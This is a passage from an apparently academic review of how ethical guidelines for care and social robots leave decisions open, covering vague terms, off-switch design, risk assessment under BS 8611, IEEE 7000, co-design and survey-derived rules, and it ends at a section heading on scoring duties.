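The formal definition of conflict assumes that a designer knows which options each guideline permits, but many guidelines don't determine this. For example, a regulator who required "basic" privacy protection in every robot would still have to decide what counts as basic. Better drafting can remove some of this doubt. The rest comes from limits on what robots can perceive and from how early designers have to make decisions.

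### Words without an agreed threshold

The British principle on deception doesn't define "vulnerable", as Collins complained, and van Maris and colleagues add that it doesn't specify who should decide whether a user is vulnerable. Suppose a fit, sharp engineer of 70 lives with a talkative robot and understands exactly how it works. His wife died three weeks ago, and he now talks to the robot until two in the morning. A designer who went by age or diagnosis would not call him vulnerable. His daughter probably would, though she might change her mind by the spring.

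Van Maris and colleagues want designers to treat every user as vulnerable, so that nobody has to classify users. But they also want additional requirements for people in vulnerable groups, so somebody would still have to decide who belongs to those groups. Their main principle, that every interaction must be "ethically acceptable", is vaguer than the British wording, which at least names the exploitation it forbids. However, they supplement this principle with more specific rules and suggest setting up groups to review interactions.

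The planned Chinese standard may restrict "excessive" companionship, which raises a similar question of degree that a limit on hours of use would not answer. "Dignity" is harder to define because people disagree about what it consists of as well as how much is enough. Suppose a man with a tremor can feed himself, but takes forty minutes and spills soup on his shirt. One carer might want a robot to feed him so that he stays clean in front of the other residents, while another might want it to let him feed himself. Both would be appealing to his dignity, and no numerical threshold would settle which is right.

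For *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) worked inside a company that develops care robots and interviewed 19 robotics engineers and caregivers. The two groups interpreted the same care values differently. Engineers and caregivers can therefore agree on a list of values, and the engineers can still build something the caregivers did not intend.

### Phrases that leave the decision to the designer

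Riek and Howard qualify five of their 15 principles with the phrase "reasonable design objectives". Four, including the one on privacy, require compliance "to the greatest extent" consistent with those objectives, and the fifth allows humanoid form only as far as the objectives require.

This wording restricts designers once the robot's objective is set. If the objective is to recognise the robot's owner, "the greatest extent" of privacy means storing one face securely and nothing else. Most of the designer's freedom lies in choosing the objective. A company that aims to recognise everyone who has ever visited the house can justify storing many more faces. A company that aims to sell the robot for under $500 can leave out the onboard computer for processing video. The code doesn't specify whether either objective is reasonable.

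Removing the qualification would not help much, because an absolute right to privacy would rule out almost any robot with a camera. Many laws also use the word "reasonable", but court decisions gradually clarify what it means. No professional society enforces Riek and Howard's code, so no comparable body of decisions exists.

Readers could also take the qualifications as a ranking of the principles, though nothing in the paper suggests that Riek and Howard intended one. They say that a robot's decisions "must be re-constructible" for lawsuits, with no exceptions, but they let their privacy principle give way to design objectives. A literal reader could conclude that an accident log takes priority over the privacy of the people it records.

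### Decisions made before the situation exists

A human carer can decide on the spot how close to walk to a resident, but a robot's designers make much of that decision months earlier, often by choosing a number. In a thesis, Landuyt studied this with a navigation module for Tiago, a wheeled robot. The module's planner compares possible movements by adding up penalties, and the weight of each penalty determines how the robot trades one goal against another. Landuyt calls these "the hidden weights of ethics".

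In a simplified example, the planner might compare routes like this:

cost = time in seconds + w × centimetres inside a person's one-metre space

Suppose a robot scores each route by its time in seconds, plus a penalty of w for each centimetre it comes closer than a metre to a person, and takes the route with the lowest score. The direct route takes 10 seconds and passes 40 centimetres from a resident's chair, so it scores 10 + 60w. A detour takes 16 seconds and stays a metre away, so it scores 16. The robot takes the detour only if w is greater than 0.1. A guideline to respect personal space doesn't specify w, and an engineer who keeps the default value chooses between the routes without noticing.

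The same robot behaviour may not be right in every setting. Landuyt had 20 people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, compare a robot's behaviour across care settings, and they judged identical behaviour differently from one setting to another. For example, a wide detour might seem considerate in a lounge but evasive in a ward where a patient is trying to get the robot's attention.

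People also use robots in ways their designers did not plan. A family might buy a robot vacuum with a camera to clean the floor, then start using it to check whether a grandfather has fallen. The maker may have thoroughly assessed the risks of a cleaning machine but not considered what happens if the robot's battery runs out while he is on the floor.

A robot that learns adds a further difficulty, because its behaviour can change after the assessment. Suppose a robot learns that a resident resists less when it starts to help her up before asking. Nobody programmed that behaviour, and the tests may not have covered it. Torras quotes the philosopher Norbert Bilbeny's observation that a robot, unlike a person, can pass on exactly everything it knows to another. A bad habit learned with one resident could therefore spread to thousands of other robots. China's research guidelines require a new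 risk assessment after a major update, but a robot that changes slightly every day may never have a major update.

### Facts the robot cannot perceive

A rule can be clear to a person and still be hard for a robot to apply. Suppose a guideline requires the robot to call for help if its user seriously threatens to harm herself. She hears a familiar advertisement and says that if it plays once more she will jump out of the window. Her sister would recognize the joke from her tone and from having heard it before. The robot has to infer from her words, voice and face whether she means it.

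Torras warns that mistakes in reading emotions can put people in danger, for instance if a robot fails to call an emergency service. Mistakes in the other direction also do harm, as with lie detectors, which Torras says were much more likely to stigmatise innocent people than to identify guilty ones.

Some invented figures show why both mistakes are hard to avoid. Suppose the woman makes 200 such jokes for every serious threat, and the robot recognises 95% of serious threats but also mistakes 2% of jokes for threats. It would raise about four false alarms for every genuine one, and her relatives might soon stop answering. A stricter setting might produce only one false alarm for every genuine one but miss three serious threats in ten. The robot's limited perception therefore creates a threshold problem that the guideline did not seem to have, because the designer has to decide how many false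 alarms to accept to detect one more threat. More capable AI models can reduce both errors, but the designer faces this decision as long as some remain.

Rules about competence are also hard to apply. A robot can hear a man refuse his pill, but it cannot directly observe whether he understands the consequences. It has to rely on signs such as whether he remembers the date, and a person can get the date wrong and still understand the risk of a stroke.

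### One off-switch rule, three robots

Riek and Howard's demand for an "obvious" way to opt out, such as a kill switch, leads to three different designs when applied to three robots, even though it seems unusually concrete.

| Robot | If the switch cuts the power at once | A safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled guide in a shop | It stands still | The same |
| Robot lifting a patient | It may drop her, unless its joints have brakes | It holds her still until a carer chooses a direction |
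| Walking humanoid | It falls over | It opens its hands and crouches, then the power goes off |

Safety engineers already distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately, bringing it to rest and then cutting the power, and bringing it to rest with the power left on. A designer can't tell from the ethical principle which kind of stop to use.

The shop guide is easy to stop, but the meaning of "opt out" is unclear. A large red button on its chest would be obvious to every customer, but children could use it to keep the robot out of service for hours. A customer who dislikes robots wants to avoid the interaction but still get help, so switching the robot off does little for her unless a member of staff is available. Torras thinks people should be able to choose to deal only with humans, but admits that this is hard to put into practice.

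The danger with the lifting robot is that it could drop the patient. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) found that caregivers associated different ethical concerns with different types of robot. One caregiver said that the only fear about a robot that helps patients into bed was of it "hurting, dropping someone, or malfunctioning". Lowering the patient slowly usually prevents a drop, but if she pressed the switch because her hand was caught between the robot and the bed rail, lowering her would crush it. The robot should therefore wait for a carer to choose whether to raise or lower her, and it needs a default in case no carer comes.

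A walking humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power could make it fall on whoever pressed the switch. A controlled crouch is safer but takes a few seconds, which is too long for someone whose wrist the robot is gripping. Opening its hands at once would free that person, but would be dangerous if the robot were also carrying a baby or a pan of hot oil. And if the fault is in the software that keeps it balanced, the robot may be unable to crouch, and cutting the power immediately may be the only way to stop it.

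All three designs could comply with the principle. A humanoid with no switch could also comply if its maker argued successfully that staying upright was a reasonable objective and that any switch would put that at risk. The principle would be more useful if it stated its purpose, which is presumably to let people end an unwanted interaction without anyone getting hurt. A designer could then reject the humanoid with no switch and test the other three designs against likely accidents.

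### Whether human norms can fill the gaps

When a guideline doesn't cover a situation, a designer can fall back on Riek and Howard's comparison with a respectful human. The comparison works best if people expect the same of robots as of humans.

An earlier series of surveys had found little evidence that people apply different standards to humans and robots. *Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent* (2024) partly repeated that work in two online experiments and reanalysed data from a 2021 book, *How Humans Judge Machines*. Respondents generally rated an action as less ethical when a robot performed it, but the differences were small and depended on the scenario. The paper therefore concludes that ethical rules for robots can be derived from those for people.

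Forced treatment seems to be an important exception. For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues first interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, who worried mainly about autonomy and trust. They then ran four experiments with 2,150 participants in total. In the written scenarios, a doctor orders a nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, to medicate an unwilling patient by force, and the nurse obeys or refuses.

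Participants were more accepting of forced medication by the human nurse than by the robot. They also preferred nurses, whether human or robot, who respected the patient's wishes and disobeyed the doctor. These results held when the researchers varied how competent the nurse was, whether the patient later died, and whether the supervision was fully automated.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a small average difference can hide a larger one in a particular situation. Together they suggest that designers can borrow prohibitions from human ethics more safely than permissions. If a human nurse must not force a tablet on a competent patient, neither should a robot. But if a hospital allows a nurse to restrain a patient in an emergency, its managers need separate reasons to let a robot do it. This rule has exceptions, such as an earlier finding, cited by Laakasuo and colleagues,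 that people were more willing to accept disobedience from an AI than from a human when the order was for a lethal military action.

All of this evidence concerns what people find acceptable in short written stories. It cannot show that their judgments are right, or how they would react to a robot at their own bedside. Human norms also give little guidance on abilities that humans lack. A carer who helps a woman wash will see her naked and may remember it, but cannot send anyone the memory as a video. The norms for human carers therefore give a designer no guidance on how long a robot should store images of her.

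### Ordinary moments instead of dilemmas

Debates about machine ethics often use trolley problems, in which someone must choose between causing one death and allowing several. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, argue that researchers in human-robot interaction should pay more attention to ordinary contact, including touch and physical presence, whose interests a robot serves during a conversation, and how it affects groups of people. In most experiments at the time, researchers put one person with one robot for a short session and asked questions such as how likeable the robot was.

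In one imagined scene, a child playing a clapping game with a robot in the living room makes a mistake and shoves it. A parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot detects the child's distress, shows a game on its chest screen and invites the child to sit on its warm lap. It has responded to an emotional need, as Riek and Howard's code requires. But it has also come between a parent and child who might otherwise have made up, and taught the child that comfort follows a shove. The robot also plays its manufacturer's jingle during high fives, so an affectionate gesture doubles as an advertisement. A designer who looked only for serious harms would probably miss these problems.

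Their second scene is set in a senior centre. A resident's mood has improved since she began confiding in the robot, which remembers their talks. Staff rely on the robot to report signs of illness, and other residents want more time with it. The resident has also been bringing in sugary food that her doctors and family have asked the centre to keep from her. One evening she asks the robot to stay late and keep a secret about her health. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that any solution fully protects every interest. They suggest it may be better for the robot to tell her the limits of its confidentiality, even if that disappoints her. They also suggest that designers might distinguish between listening that stores what a person says and listening that keeps no record.

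Their argument is a good guide to what researchers should study, because lap invitations and requests for secrecy are likely to be far more common than choices between lives. They want longer studies that also examine how people treat one another after the robot has been there. But observing more ordinary interactions does not by itself set a threshold. A year of recordings might show that the child now goes to the robot before going to the parent, and people would still have to decide how much that matters.

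### How developers use guidelines

Developers can use good judgement to settle some of what a guideline leaves open, but only if they know the guideline exists. In *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?*, Tanqueray and Larsson (2023) asked three social robotics experts in industry which laws or guides informed their designs. All three could name only the EU's data protection regulation. One joked that because of the law his robot had a random button, and he did not know why it was there. His team had complied with a precise requirement, but he could not judge whether the button served the requirement's purpose because he did not know what that purpose was.

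Another interviewee compared her work to that of a doctor, who has strict regulations that also provide guidance. At the conference, a team of roboticists reported that BS 8611 did not match how roboticists work or what users considered an ethical robot. Three interviews cannot show how common such views are, and knowledge of the guidelines may have improved since 2021.

Published research offers broader but less direct evidence. *Past, Present, and Future* (2024), a review of emotionally responsive robots for well-being, compared the ethical discussions in research papers with Riek and Howard's code. The papers covered all the principles on human dignity, discussed legal matters less thoroughly, and largely neglected the principles on hidden operators and humanoid form. Those last two principles would restrict the researchers' own methods and machines, which may be one reason the papers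 gave them little attention.

Developers who know about a guideline may still not apply it. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) cites several studies in which guidelines resonated with AI developers but did not change their practice. The nine practitioners in its own small study indicated that ethics came up more often in the later phases of a project, when changing a design usually costs more.

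More specific guidelines are better received, at least in ordinary software development. *What Should I Do?* (2026) tested 35 guidelines for using AI responsibly in software work, most of them written for particular tasks. Developers' ratings were 92% positive for clarity, 91% for relevance and 89% for being worth adopting. But the guidelines came from developers' own answers, and many participants said they were already working towards these practices. The high ratings therefore show that developers understand and like specific advice, but not that they would accept it if it meant dropping a feature or losing a sale.

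Ethicists have no agreed method for weighing the values either. In their review of elderly care, Leineweber and colleagues did not weigh the arguments, because no accepted procedure for doing so exists. They leave that step to decision-makers, who have to apply the arguments to their own circumstances.

### The defence of vague principles

Defenders of broad principles can reply that the principles were never meant to be precise. The British group meant its principles to inform debate, and people who would never agree on a value for w can agree that robots should respect personal space and start the discussion there. Riek and Howard want practitioners to take responsibility for ethics and make it a routine part of their work. They especially want to avoid suggesting that ethicists should tell engineers what they may and may not do. Broad principles fit that aim because they leave practitioners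 room for judgement.

Broad principles also remain useful as products change. A rule written in 2010 about a toy's recorded phrases would be little help with a robot that composes its own sentences, but the British principle against exploiting vulnerable users still applies. Narrow rules are easier to evade. For example, if a standard forbade robots to shed tears, a manufacturer could build one that sobs without them.

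This is a good answer to anyone who expects a page of principles to work like an engineering standard, but it is less useful to a designer with a deadline, because the robot will need some value for w when it ships and the debate may still be going on. Principles also cannot start a discussion among developers who have never heard of them, and a buyer cannot use them to check whether a particular robot complies. A company that has never written down what it means by "vulnerable" can reinterpret the word for each new product, and nobody outside can show that it has broken its own principles.

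## Resolving conflicts during design

Designers cannot wait for the debate over principles to end, so researchers and standards organisations have proposed methods for settling conflicts before a robot ships. Each method uses at least one of the four remedies: adding an option, narrowing a guideline, ranking guidelines or weighing them case by case. Redesign is the natural first step because it can sometimes add an option that satisfies every guideline in full.

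### Redesigning a companion called NIKA

*Should my robot know what's best for me?* (Fronemann, Pollmann and Loh, 2021) works through such a redesign for NIKA, a fictional companion robot for older people living at home. Its fictional user, Frank, is an 82-year-old widower who is getting a bit forgetful and bought the robot at his daughter's suggestion. The researchers based him on interviews with older people, visits to a day-care centre and a workshop with care experts.

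The first design of NIKA followed the usual rules for user-friendly software, which aim at "seamless interaction". Frank accepts the robot's terms and conditions just by turning it on. NIKA chats with him and builds a profile from his answers, so he has no forms or menus. Later it suggests afternoon quizzes to keep his mind active, having learned that he is not a morning person. If he declines, it argues with him and then acts sad. It records which tactics worked so that it can use them again.

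The features that spare Frank effort also take decisions away from him. He never chose to let the cameras record, and he cannot tell why the robot has come to his chair. Suppose the designer must choose between a set-up that starts collecting data at once and one that explains every sensor and every use of the data before the robot does anything else. A guideline on ease of use rules out the explanation, but a guideline on informed consent requires it.

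Fronemann and colleagues add a third option, which spreads the explanation over short steps. A light shows that NIKA is on. The robot then introduces its sensors one at a time and asks permission before activating each. Its ears light up while it listens, and movable eyelids cover its cameras when they are off. If Frank refuses the cameras, he can still use a more limited robot. NIKA later reminds him of his choices and asks again, and an app lets him change the settings without discussing them in front of guests.

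To make room for this set-up, the researchers revised five design principles.

| Principle | In the first design | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | NIKA starts talking, which implies that it is on | It also tells Frank which data it used, what it concluded and how he can change that |
| Low cognitive load | It keeps its data processing out of sight | It explains the processing in small pieces, when each becomes relevant |
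| Error prevention | It keeps him from making mistakes in operating it | It also helps him avoid privacy mistakes, such as forgetting that a camera is on |
| Consistency | It always beeps when it approaches | It also uses the same signal for a sensor every time |
| Efficiency | It needs as few steps as possible from him | It keeps the steps short but does not hide decisions to save time |

These revisions narrow the principles. In the first design, the principle of keeping Frank's cognitive load low was a reason not to ask him any question that was not needed to get the robot working. The revised principle allows short, well-timed questions about his privacy.

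The researchers also change how NIKA offers the quiz. It may give Frank reasons to play, such as his earlier request for reminders, but if he still declines, it leaves him alone and tries again later. If he keeps declining, it asks whether he enjoys quizzes at all. The researchers remove the robot's pretense of sadness because they consider it too manipulative even for weak paternalism, which serves goals Frank has stated.

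The case for this design is untested, because nobody has built NIKA or tried the longer set-up with a real 82-year-old. Fronemann and colleagues call for long-term studies and are unsure how well spoken explanations of privacy settings would work. A forgetful man might not remember two months later what the lit ears mean. The robot also asks for its own permissions, although Berzuk and colleagues warn that a robot's social presence can influence the answer. The researchers also assume that Frank wants to keep mentally fit because he bought the robot, but buying it was his daughter's idea. NIKA could ask him on the first day whether he wants this help.

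The redesign can also bring the conflict back, because in severe cases of non-compliance the researchers would have NIKA inform a trusted third party instead of manipulating Frank. That seems excessive for a skipped quiz. When someone refuses an anticoagulant, it is exactly the disclosure that the woman in the tablet case forbade.

### Ethical risk assessment under BS 8611

Designers have to notice a problem before they can fix it through redesign, and BS 8611 offers a systematic way to look for problems, adapted from machine safety. A team lists the hazards, judges how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and chooses changes to reduce the risk. According to a trade press article, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), designers should remove a hazard from the design if possible and otherwise add safeguards. The remaining risk should be as low as reasonably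 practicable, and in general no higher than if a human performed the same action.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, tried the method on RoboTed, a fictional teddy bear that recognises its owner, tells stories, crawls, and lets parents watch and speak through it. They identified 13 hazards, including these six:

| Hazard | Risk | Proposed change |
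|---|---|---|
| The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | The bear announces that it needs to sleep |
| She believes that it has feelings for her | Medium | It avoids remarks such as "I like you" |
| She cannot tell when her parents are listening | High | It notifies her, and her parents speak in their own voices |
| Her parents rely on it to mind her | High | Remove the childminding function |
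| Someone steals images or recordings of her | Medium | Delete personal data immediately after use |
| Nobody can investigate an accident | High | Build in a secure data log |

The exercise mostly adds options, though taking out the childminding function removes one. It can also create conflicts, because a change that reduces one hazard may increase another. For example, deleting data at once leaves nothing for the accident log. Winfield and colleagues avoid this conflict by deleting what the bear sends to the internet and keeping only the last few hours in a log inside the toy. They do not mention a similar problem with the sleep function. A bear that says it needs to sleep claims a need it does not have, which encourages the belief that it is alive. It could limit play just as well by saying "Playtime is over" instead.

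Winfield and colleagues also assessed a toy already on sale. Purrble is a small plush animal with a vibrating "heartbeat" that slows as a child strokes it, which is meant to calm the child too. Its software only keeps a score, adding one point for a touch on the back and subtracting 20 for being upside down. Purrble has no network connection and collects no data, so the team found no privacy hazards. But they saw that the toy, meant to reduce anxiety, could cause it if a child came to depend on Purrble and the batteries died. Classmates might also take the toy as a sign of mental health problems and bully its owner. The researchers note that BS 8611's list does not easily reveal such indirect harms, which they found because the team included psychologists and social scientists as well as engineers.

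Other researchers have tried to make the search less dependent on who takes part. *EHAZOP* (2024) adapts a technique that engineers use to find hazards in chemical plants. Participants take each of the robot's functions and apply guidewords to it, such as MORE or OPPOSITE, to imagine how it could go wrong. They found seven hazards by applying MORE to the social function of an assistive robot called Ari. Most participants thought they could have found four of these without the guideword but would probably have missed the other three. That is their own estimate, and a second team working without guidewords would be a better check. The choice of participants still matters. *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) reports that structured workshops work well with a suitably diverse group, since ethical hazards differ between groups of users.

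Finding a hazard is easier than deciding how much of it to accept. In the tablet case, a team could reasonably rate both an unreported refusal and an unwanted disclosure as high risks. Lowering either risk raises the other, and the ratings give the team no common scale for comparing a stroke with a breach of confidence. Comparing the robot with a human carer does not help, because the carer would face the same choice.

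### Ranking values with IEEE 7000

A company can make that choice by ranking the values before it writes the robot's specification. IEEE 7000 sets out five processes for this:

1. The team describes how and where people will use the system, and whom it will affect.
2. It works with those people to find the values at stake and rank them. It considers the system's benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties that it might lead someone to break.
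3. It turns the values with the highest priority into requirements that engineers can test.
4. It designs the system to meet them, and treats a failure to do so as a risk to control.
5. Throughout, it keeps people informed about how it handled the ethical concerns.

A team that does not know which values to look for can start from a list. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* offers one in a web tool, the HRI Value Compass, which draws on 43 publications and two focus groups of ethics experts. The publications came from North America and Western Europe, so the list is likely to miss values that matter to a team in Lagos or Osaka.

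For the care robot, the third process might turn "privacy" into "the robot reports no refused dose unless the user has agreed". An engineer can test that sentence and a manager can trace it to the original value, which is an advantage over a page of principles. But a ranking of general values, like any fixed ranking, needs exceptions to treat a skipped vitamin differently from a skipped anticoagulant. The standard also prescribes a process but not its result, so a company could follow all five steps, consult only buyers who want to monitor their parents, and rank privacy last.

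### Designing around the values of care

In value sensitive design, designers identify the people a technology affects and their values, and build those values in from the start. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe developed a care-centred version. In *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots*, she applies it to a hypothetical hospital robot, the "wee-bot", from the first idea through successive prototypes.

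Her method starts with four elements of good care, taken from the care ethicist Joan Tronto. A carer should notice the patient's needs, take responsibility for them, meet them competently, and respond to how the patient reacts. The designer studies how carers do a particular job, identifies where each element occurs, and gives the robot a role that preserves all four.

The wee-bot collects urine from children undergoing chemotherapy. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) explains that the urine contains toxins that can pass through a nurse's skin, and that nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. A fully automatic robot would protect the nurse but could take her out of the child's care. The wee-bot therefore travels to the room alone but waits outside the bathroom until the nurse confirms that she is there. It takes the sample from the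 toilet or waste bin, never from the child's body. Then it reports to the nurse, who either sends the robot to the laboratory or has it run the test itself.

This design adds an option that serves both the nurse's safety and the child's care. A busy hospital could still defeat the design's purpose. A nurse can press "confirm" without looking up, and a manager who wants to save her time can ask the manufacturer to remove the button. For the design to work as intended, the hospital also has to give her enough time to look before she confirms.

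### Which parts of care suit a robot

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe use the same example to ask which activities people should hand to robots at all. They distinguish goal-directed activities, whose main point is an outside result, such as getting to work, from practice-oriented ones, whose point lies largely in doing them, such as chatting to friends over a drink. In their view, robots may take over goal-directed activities as long as people keep the practice-oriented ones.

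Most care is both goal-directed and practice-oriented, so activities are divided into smaller parts. Picking up a child's urine sample is goal-directed, while staying in touch with the child is practice-oriented. A nurse can stay in touch with the child without picking up the sample. In effect, this division narrows a guideline that calls for human care to the parts in which human contact matters.

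Lifting a patient is harder to divide. One patient may see it only as a way to get from bed to wheelchair, and prefer a machine to a stranger's arms. Another may value the conversation and eye contact. A nurse can also check the patient's condition during the lift. The authors consider both patients' views legitimate and would generally let the patient choose, though they accept that a nursing home cannot meet every preference. They also warn that once an institution has bought lifting robots, economic pressure may leave no real choice for patients who want a human to lift them.

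The test helps with the refused tablet. Reminding the woman is goal-directed, and a robot can do it well. Finding out why she is tired of her treatment is closer to practice-oriented care, so the robot should offer to put her through to a person. Whether it may tell her nurse if she declines is a separate question, because the test covers who does the work, not who may know.

The division can also miss things that people do incidentally during a task. A nurse who goes into the bathroom to collect a sample may notice that the child has been sick or is crying. A description of the task could easily leave this out, because it is not why she went in. Designers should watch the work before they divide it up.

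### Co-design with the people affected

Researchers cannot learn everything people want by watching them, so many involve future users in the design. In *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025), 22 people considered robots that coach users in mental well-being. Six were visiting a science festival, 12 were attending a conference for women in computer science, and four were academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors did a short exercise with a real robot, and the others watched a video of one. Everyone filled in a worksheet on physical safety, data security, transparency, equality, emotional effects, and whether the robot encourages bad behaviour.

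From the answers and discussions, the researchers drew four questions for designers:

- Is the robot safe, and how can we know that?
- Who is it built for, and with whom?
- Who owns the robot and the data?
- Why use a robot?

The academics raised an objection about ownership that a designer could easily miss. They would refuse to use such a robot if their employer could see what it recorded, because they feared that a company might press staff to "perform a type of wellness" for it. A designer could respond by adding the option of having an outside health service run the robot. Co-design can therefore supply any of the four remedies, depending on what participants suggest.

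Participants pointed out that the worksheet neglected workplaces and other wider settings, so Axelsson and colleagues looked beyond its six topics. But none of the 22 participants had lived with the robot, and many were researchers or students. Their responses are useful for identifying objections but are weak evidence of how common those objections are.

The way organisers choose participants can also hide a conflict. Lalwani and Salam (2025), in *Ethically-Aware Participatory Design of a Productivity Social Robot for College Students*, interviewed 32 students, half of whom scored as having attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and invited ten to a three-hour workshop. The nine who came built prototypes and answered prompts about the ethics of their designs. They preferred a small, portable robot with a screen and disliked childlike looks, partly because they would not take advice from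 a childlike robot seriously. They rated their likelihood of using a productivity robot at 3.7 on a five-point scale. But the organisers had left out students who did not rely on technology to stay productive, and those students might have given the best reasons not to build one.

Taking part can also harm people. Zytko and Louie (2022), in *Ethical Considerations When Constructing Participatory Design Protocols for Social Robots*, planned sessions on robots that might help prevent sexual violence, and realised that survivors could relive their trauma while describing what they needed. They also worry about exploitation, since researchers build careers on projects that may take years to benefit participants, if they ever do. Rigid exercises can leave participants little say in how they contribute, so Zytko and Louie propose letting them help plan the sessions. This gives participants more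 control but takes more of their time, which a frail care home resident may not have to spare. Organisers should at least pay people and let them stop at any point. They should also check earlier findings before asking the same questions again.

### Choosing rules by survey

A survey requires much less effort from each person and reaches more people. In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), Dieter Vanderelst of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Jurgen Willems, then at the University of Hamburg, proposed choosing a care robot's rules by survey. In their scenario, Annie, an elderly woman living at home, refuses her medicine, and her robot has to weigh its duty of care against her privacy and autonomy.

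Vanderelst and Willems then surveyed people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and analysed 223 responses. Participants saw eight versions of the scenario, in which skipping the medicine would lead to conditions of differing severity, none of them fatal. For each version, they marked which of 12 actions the robot might take. Some actions threatened Annie's privacy, such as telling her doctor, and others threatened her autonomy, such as restraining her.

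Participants agreed only moderately about how intrusive the actions were. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, they scored 0.64 for autonomy and 0.37 for privacy. On whether an action was permissible, more than 75% gave the same answer for about half of the combinations of action and condition. Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules from the results:

- Always repeat the request.
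- Never restrain the patient.
- Always take some action if the result would be acute schizophrenia.
- If the condition is severe, record the refusal and tell the doctor or a trusted person.
- If it is less severe, never constrain the patient's autonomy.

Together, these rules form a ranking that changes with the severity of the danger. Serious danger overrides privacy, but the ban on restraint always applies. Unlike most of the guidelines, these rules are concrete enough to program.

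Agreement of 75% is only halfway between an even split and unanimity, since at least half of the participants must give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The participants were also not the people most affected. Vanderelst and Willems want patients, families and carers to help choose the rules, but the median age in this sample was 34 and few participants worked in health care. The scenario did not specify whether Annie could make her own decisions, so some participants may have imagined a confused woman and others a competent one.

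A more basic objection is that majority opinion does not make a rule right. Even if four out of five strangers would let the robot tell Annie's doctor, Annie would still be the one losing her privacy. Vanderelst and Willems can reply that human norms also arise from what a community accepts. That explains where norms come from, but communities have accepted some very bad ones. Surveys are more useful for warning designers about behaviour that would shock people. Near-unanimous opposition to restraint is a good reason to leave it out, but broad support for telling the doctor should not by itself override Annie's refusal. Where opinions differ widely, Robohub's article suggests that users might need to adjust the robot themselves.

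### Do these methods change finished products?

To show that a method changes products, someone would have to compare a robot's design before and after applying the method, or compare teams that used it with similar teams that did not. Most of the examples cannot provide this evidence because NIKA, RoboTed and the wee-bot do not exist, and the students' workshop ended with prototypes. Winfield and colleagues recommend washable fur and a low-battery indicator for the real product Purrble, but do not report that the company added either.

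McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, provide the closest evidence because they assessed a robot that was entering service in the radiology department of a European hospital. They began with the Ethics Canvas, a worksheet for considering everyone a technology affects. With it, they identified 49 ways in which the robot was likely to affect people and 11 ways in which its failure or misuse could affect the service, and they proposed eight measures in response. They then used BS 8611 to identify nine risks with a high likelihood of occurring and proposed eight more measures. The two methods produced different findings, which is a good reason to use both. The hospital would still need to carry out the 16 measures and find out whether they helped anyone.

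A company may also have a commercial reason to ignore what it finds. In *Beyond the Metal Flesh*, Boch, Ryan and colleagues (2023) describe three main trade-offs for care robots, one of which is between the patient's interests and profit. Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a toy company could make all the changes they suggest and still earn an adequate return. The law can be more effective in such cases. Winfield and colleagues mention My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that Germany banned because of its privacy risks.

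### A decision record for the refused tablet

Outsiders could judge these methods better if companies wrote down what they decided and why. The following example, for an imaginary care robot, shows how simple such a record can be.

| Entry | Decision |
|---|---|
| Situation | A woman who can make her own decisions refuses her anticoagulant and asks the robot to tell nobody |
| Guidelines in conflict | Make sure someone able to judge the danger knows; disclose nothing about her health without her consent |
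| Options added | At set-up, she chooses which refusals her nurse may hear about. After a refusal, the robot offers to call her pharmacist |
| Ranking chosen | If she agrees to neither, privacy comes first. The robot explains the risk, offers the tablet once more later, and tells nobody |
| Reason | She understands the danger and can phone her nurse herself. If the robot reported her, she might stop using it |
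| Cost accepted | She may have a stroke that a call to the nurse would have prevented |
| Meaning of "disclose" | Includes any log that the nurse can open |
| Limits | If she seems confused, the robot asks a contact she has chosen to ring her, without mentioning the tablet. If she collapses, it calls an ambulance |
| Person responsible | The manufacturer's head of clinical safety, by name |
| Review | 1 June 2027, or within a week of a serious injury, a complaint or a relevant software update |

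The record combines three remedies. The set-up question and the pharmacist call add options, the limits narrow the privacy guideline, and the ranking applies when neither new option works. The record also settles whether the nurse's log counts as disclosure, which the privacy guideline left unclear.

A doctor could object that health should rank first, because the damage from a stroke may be permanent and an unwelcome phone call is soon over. The participants in Vanderelst and Willems's survey might well have agreed. But the same argument would let a human carer report every dangerous choice a competent patient makes. A company that ranked health first could defend its choice in the same format, as long as it told the user before she came to rely on the robot.

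Naming a responsible person makes it harder for the manufacturer and the care provider to blame each other later. It could also tempt that person to write a record that protects the company, so somebody outside the design team should read it. An inspector can then refuse a pill in front of the robot and check whether the robot responds as described in the record.

The review can test the decision as well as the machine. By June, the company could count how many users allowed reports to their nurse and how many accepted a call to the pharmacist, without identifying any of them. If almost nobody accepts the call, the new option is not working, and the head of clinical safety has to find a better one or justify the ranking without relying on it.

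## Letting the robot weigh the considerations itself

The decision record for the refused tablet fixes the robot's response months in advance. If the woman agrees to neither new option, the robot tells nobody. Whoever wrote that entry could not know whether she would miss one dose or ten. Some researchers would therefore let the robot decide, because it will have more information when the situation arises.

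To choose for itself, a robot has to represent the actions open to it, the likely effects of each, the values those effects help or harm, and the priority of each value. The navigation planner with the penalty w already does this on a small scale when it trades speed against personal space. Extending this to care decisions is harder because respect for a refusal, unlike personal space, can't be measured as a distance.

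### Scoring duties

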